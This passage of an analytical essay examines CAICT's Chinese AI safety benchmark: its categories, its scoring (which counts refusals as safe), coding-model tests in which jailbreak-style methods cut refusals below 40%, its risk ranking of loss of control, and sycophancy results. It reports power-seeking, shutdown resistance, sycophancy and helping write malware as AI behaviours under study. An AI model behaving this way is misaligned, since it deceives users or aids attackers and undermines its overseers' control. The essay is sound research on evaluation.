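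However, MIIT and the censors are less separate than this reply suggests. The main standard's first listed drafter is the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which, like CAICT, belongs to MIIT. The CAC helped found AIIA, and CAICT's benchmark has a category for politically sensitive content.

CAICT also has a commercial reason to test content, since companies facing a CAC review would probably value a test that found forbidden outputs beforehand. Such a test would serve industry by helping companies comply with censorship, so both sceptical claims would be partly right about it.

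### What CAICT says and tests

CAICT's November 2025 report most directly supports Colville's missing premise. According to Concordia AI, CAICT observed that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods, but that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. This is close to Colville's view, and CAICT has little obvious reason to exaggerate the difference.

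Still, CAICT was describing a general tendency, which does not show that it thinks the balance is right. Domestic law covers privacy and intellectual property as well as political speech. There are also exceptions to the tendency. Elmgren and Guest point out that the Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench checks whether models will help users with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

A test of DeepSeek's R1 is more revealing because it shows what CAICT looked for in a new type of model. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested the 671-billion-parameter version and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. They called this a "new type of content security risk", ChinAI reports. A censor would have reason to worry, since a model could set out forbidden material in its reasoning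 and still give an acceptable final answer. Ant also helped draft all three standards that Colville and CSET discuss.

The 6% figure does not show how much of the material was political, because "sensitive" content could include violence or pornography, as the core values heading does in the main standard. But the test counts against the idea that CAICT leaves content control to the CAC. CAICT and Ant looked for forbidden content in the same reasoning that someone worried about loss of control might have read for signs of deception.

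CAICT does treat forbidden content as a safety problem, and at least some signatories probably read the pledge with that in mind. But Colville's argument needs the stronger premise that CAICT puts political security ahead of other dangers, and one test of R1 and a general remark about Chinese benchmarks are not enough to show that.

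## What CAICT's tests and risk rankings show

CAICT's tests and risk rankings are better evidence of its priorities. The tests have covered offensive content, privacy, false statements and, since 2025, malicious code. CAICT now says it plans to test for deception and loss of control, but it does not seem to have published any results on them. It ranks loss of control as a lower risk than data leaks from chatbots.

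### How the benchmark works

CAICT built the AI Safety Benchmark with AIIA's safety governance committee. It consists of 400,000 questions in Chinese and covers text, images and video. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the questions fell into three categories by August 2024:

- Social ethics: bias, insults, public order and morality, physical and mental health, and what CAICT calls "AI consciousness".
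- Data security: personal privacy and company secrets.
- "Bottom lines and red lines": politically sensitive content and illegal content.

The name of the last category could easily mislead a foreign reader, because CAICT's red lines concern political and illegal content, unlike those in the Seoul commitments. CAICT's earlier name for the category, "content security", was clearer.

In the first round, in early 2024, CAICT asked eight models 7,343 questions, less than 2% of the question bank. Seven of the models were Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Zhipu's ChatGLM3, and the eighth was Meta's Llama 2. The models were fairly small. The largest had 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 671 billion for the version of DeepSeek's R1 that CAICT tested later.

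CAICT gave each model two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions the model answers accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counts questions the model refuses to answer. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 well, refuses 30 and answers 10 badly. Its responsibility score is 60% and its safety score is 90%.

Refusing therefore counts as safe. A model that refused everything would score 100% for safety and 0% for responsibility, so the safety score means little without the responsibility score. Both scores depend on what CAICT considers an appropriate answer, which matters a lot for questions about morality or public order.

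The 12 categories in that round were:

- ethnic, religious and gender bias
- pornographic and violent content
- public order and morality
- psychological pressure
- dangerous chemicals
- personal information, intellectual property and corporate confidentiality
- "anti-human tendencies"

None of the published categories is for political content, although the question bank has a category for it. If CAICT put political security first, as Colville's argument requires, we would expect political content to be among them. CAICT may have tested political content without publishing the results, and "public order and morality" could include some political speech. Still, most of the published categories would be familiar to a consumer regulator in any country.

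Only two categories are close to frontier risk. The questions on dangerous chemicals might concern weapons or, equally, household poisons. The "anti-human" questions belong to the "AI consciousness" group, and translators have disagreed about the other item in that group.

### "Rights" or "power"

Ding translated the other item as "appeal for power" in ChinAI, while Elmgren and Guest translated it as "appeals for rights". The Chinese words for power (权力) and rights (权利) are both pronounced *quanli* and differ by one character. CAICT's chart uses the word for rights.

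Elmgren and Guest still took seriously the possibility that "rights" was a typo for "power", because the chart has two other obvious mistakes. It lists "input security" twice, where one entry should presumably be "output security". It also uses a character meaning "explosives" where the context calls for one that sounds the same and means "violence". A similar slip could have produced "rights" instead of "power", in which case the item would mean something like "power-seeking".

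But they also found at least two Chinese legal articles that use the same phrase, with "rights", to mean that AI systems might ask people for rights. They concluded that "appeals for rights" was the most likely meaning. That seems correct, since the phrase makes sense as printed and other writers use it.

The choice affects how much concern about loss of control the benchmark appears to show. Many researchers fear that an advanced AI system would seek power, for instance by gathering resources or resisting shutdown, because power helps with almost any goal. If CAICT was testing for that in April 2024, it was working on a central worry of Western AI safety. A chatbot that asks for rights is a smaller problem. Elmgren and Guest could not tell whether CAICT would treat a request for rights as a sign of the model's actual desires, or was only worried that users might believe it had them.

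Even "power" would be fairly weak evidence that a model seeks power, because these tests record a model's answers to questions. A model might say it wants power because it learned from science fiction, and one that really sought power would have reason to deny it. The item is also missing from the first round's 12 categories, so CAICT may not have tested it then.

### Did the tests become narrower?

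In mid-2025, Ding judged the benchmark against the same item and concluded that its focus was narrowing to hallucination. He withdrew the claim in March 2026 because of the coding tests.

Ding's correction in ChinAI (2026) may concede too much. CAICT released the coding results in July 2025, at about the time of his original post, so there may have been little for him to overlook when he wrote it. Concordia AI had read the correction and still judged that the published results for 2025 had narrowed to hallucination and coding. Ding was right that CAICT was publishing on fewer subjects than in 2024, though he was wrong that only hallucination was left.

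| Round | Models tested | Subject of the published results |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 8 language models | 12 categories, mostly content, bias and privacy |
| Late 2024 | 9 models that handle several media, 7 language models | Resistance to attacks such as prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) |
| Early 2025 | Ding gives no number | Hallucination |
| July 2025 | 15 coding models | Faulty and malicious code |
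| Early 2026 | AI agents that run on a user's device | Harmful content and malicious tasks |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 26 models | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |

CAICT seems to have moved from testing many subjects lightly to studying one at a time. Outsiders can learn more about severe harm from the narrower coding tests than they could from the 12 categories.

### The coding tests

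CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. It rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

The tests covered three kinds of task, according to Concordia AI:

- Writing code from a description. This gave the worst results. People without expertise got working attack code in about a third of attempts, and about a tenth of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced ways to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
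- Rewriting existing code. The models resisted malicious requests only a little more than half the time.
- Explaining code in words. The models made errors, but CAICT thought this task had less potential for misuse.

These tests, which have nothing to do with political speech, are the best evidence that CAICT takes at least one frontier risk seriously. CAICT warned that coding models could make cyberattacks autonomous and widespread, then measured how readily the models would help with them. It also published unflattering results about three of China's best-known developers, which a body that existed only to promote Chinese AI would have had little reason to do.

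All three companies had signed the AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to red-team models before release. Some of the models may be older than the pledge, but if the companies did test them, the resulting safeguards were weak.

The tests show how often a model helps, but not how much difference its help makes. Some of the attack code, for example, may have been easy to find online. The tests also don't show whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself, which is closer to what CAICT warned about. The tested models are more than a year old, and AI coding has improved a lot since then.

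CAICT published the full coding results with its November 2025 research report. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 had a "200% surge" in harmful outputs when testers tried to induce them. Read literally, that means three times as many as before, but the figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. The report also covers work by Peking University researchers, who found that a short, innocent-looking prompt about paths in a tree could send DeepSeek's R1 into reasoning that never ended.

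### How CAICT ranks risks

In the same report, CAICT proposed prioritizing risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is.

| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries |
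| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI |
| Low | Limited | Not specified | Early for some | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage |

Loss of control therefore ranks below a chatbot that leaks data, although CAICT accepts that loss of control would be far more harmful. This order makes some sense if the ranking is a list of what regulators should deal with this year. Regulators know how to prevent data leaks, and CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

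CAICT's ranking is harder to defend as a measure of how much each risk matters. If losing control of an AI system were a million times worse than a data leak and a thousand times less likely, its expected harm would still be a thousand times greater. CAICT's method also seems to count the technology's immaturity twice, because that immaturity is the main reason to think loss of control is unlikely soon.

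CAICT's description of frontier risks is thin as well. It lists "alignment resistance" and the development of self-awareness, and supports the latter with a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. This is a poor example, because two programs can exchange messages in code without being aware of anything. It suggests that CAICT had thought much less about loss of control than about malware.

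The omission of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse is more puzzling. The ranking method cannot explain it, because a low-priority risk would still appear on the list. The subject was evidently not off limits, since Yu Xiaohui had raised it in public, TC260 had covered such weapons in its framework two months earlier, and three days after CAICT's report China's State Council Information Office called the risks from AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". CAICT may have left the subject to other agencies, or may have had no test results to report.

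Concordia AI thinks CAICT pays a lot of attention to cyberattacks, some to loss of control and, in this report, none to CBRN weapons. That interpretation fits the evidence better than a general claim that CAICT does or does not care about frontier risk.

The November report and the governance report that Ding translated from slides are separate documents, though easily confused. The full text of the governance report, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), has a January 2026 date on its cover. In the preface, CAICT gives a clear industrial motive for safety, arguing that industry can develop sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel". The slides mention "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. Ding reported in ChinAI that the only results from the benchmark he found in the half he had read were about hallucination, where all 15 models had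 rates above 10%.

### The tests in 2026

CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark on 10 February 2026. It added a "frontier safety" category that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. It also added tests for AI agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance. Concordia AI called it the most thorough overhaul so far, but noted that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new version.

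In CAICT's early results, agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Chinese developers have had strong legal reasons to control what their models say, and perhaps fewer to control what the models do. CAICT also worked with researchers from two universities to disclose and patch a vulnerability in OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in China early in the year.

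CAICT does not seem to have published the results of the June and July tests as a set, and what it has published since is more limited. In November 2026, it published a test of 26 models for sycophancy. On average, the models gave in to users 9.4% of the time, and the worst did so 25.5% of the time, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). Fourteen models were above 10%, 11 were below 5%, and only one was in between, so apparently only some developers have got this problem under control.

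Sycophancy is a real alignment problem that researchers outside China also study. Testing for it doesn't clearly serve either industrial promotion or censorship, although CAICT was also checking whether models kept to the "principles" they should have, and some of those could be political. Such testing is also very different from testing whether a model would deceive its developers or evade their control.

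The certificates from CAICT's second batch of 2026 evaluations look more like the commercial service that sceptics describe. In *数美科技通过中国信通院多模态大模型安全审核能力评测* (2026), Shumei Technology advertised an "excellent" grade for its AI guardrail product and suggested that businesses consider buying it. CAICT had tested six abilities, including blocking attacks, labelling AI-generated content, giving acceptable answers to sensitive questions, and reviewing text, images, audio and video. Such a product could help a company meet content rules and stop attackers from hijacking its AI agents, and the certificate covers both.

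CAICT may also face competition within its own ministry. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, was recruiting companies and experts to build a state benchmark. The centre said current frameworks did not meet the need. Chen mentions no role for CAICT, though it could still join.

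The new benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the main national standard on generative AI. If the centre is using the standard's list, which seems likely, its benchmark will test for political content but leave out weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. CAICT's version 2.0 would then have the broader stated scope.

### What anonymous results hide

CAICT usually leaves names off its scores, which limits what outsiders can learn, even from the coding tests. Outsiders know which three companies made the models, but the overall ratings don't show whose models were high risk. Someone choosing between Qwen and GLM for a coding project learns only that most such models have weak safeguards.

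Outsiders also cannot follow a model from one round to the next, so they cannot tell whether a company fixed a problem after CAICT found it. They cannot repeat a test on the same model to see whether CAICT's score was right, or check whether companies with certificates did badly on other tests. CAICT presumably has this information and could use it to judge whether signatories are keeping their promises. Since Chinese developers publish safety results for few models, CAICT's records may be the best that exist.

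CAICT may be justified in keeping private models anonymous, because it needs their developers' cooperation to test them. That reason is much less convincing for the 15 coding models, which CAICT could have tested without permission because they were open-source.
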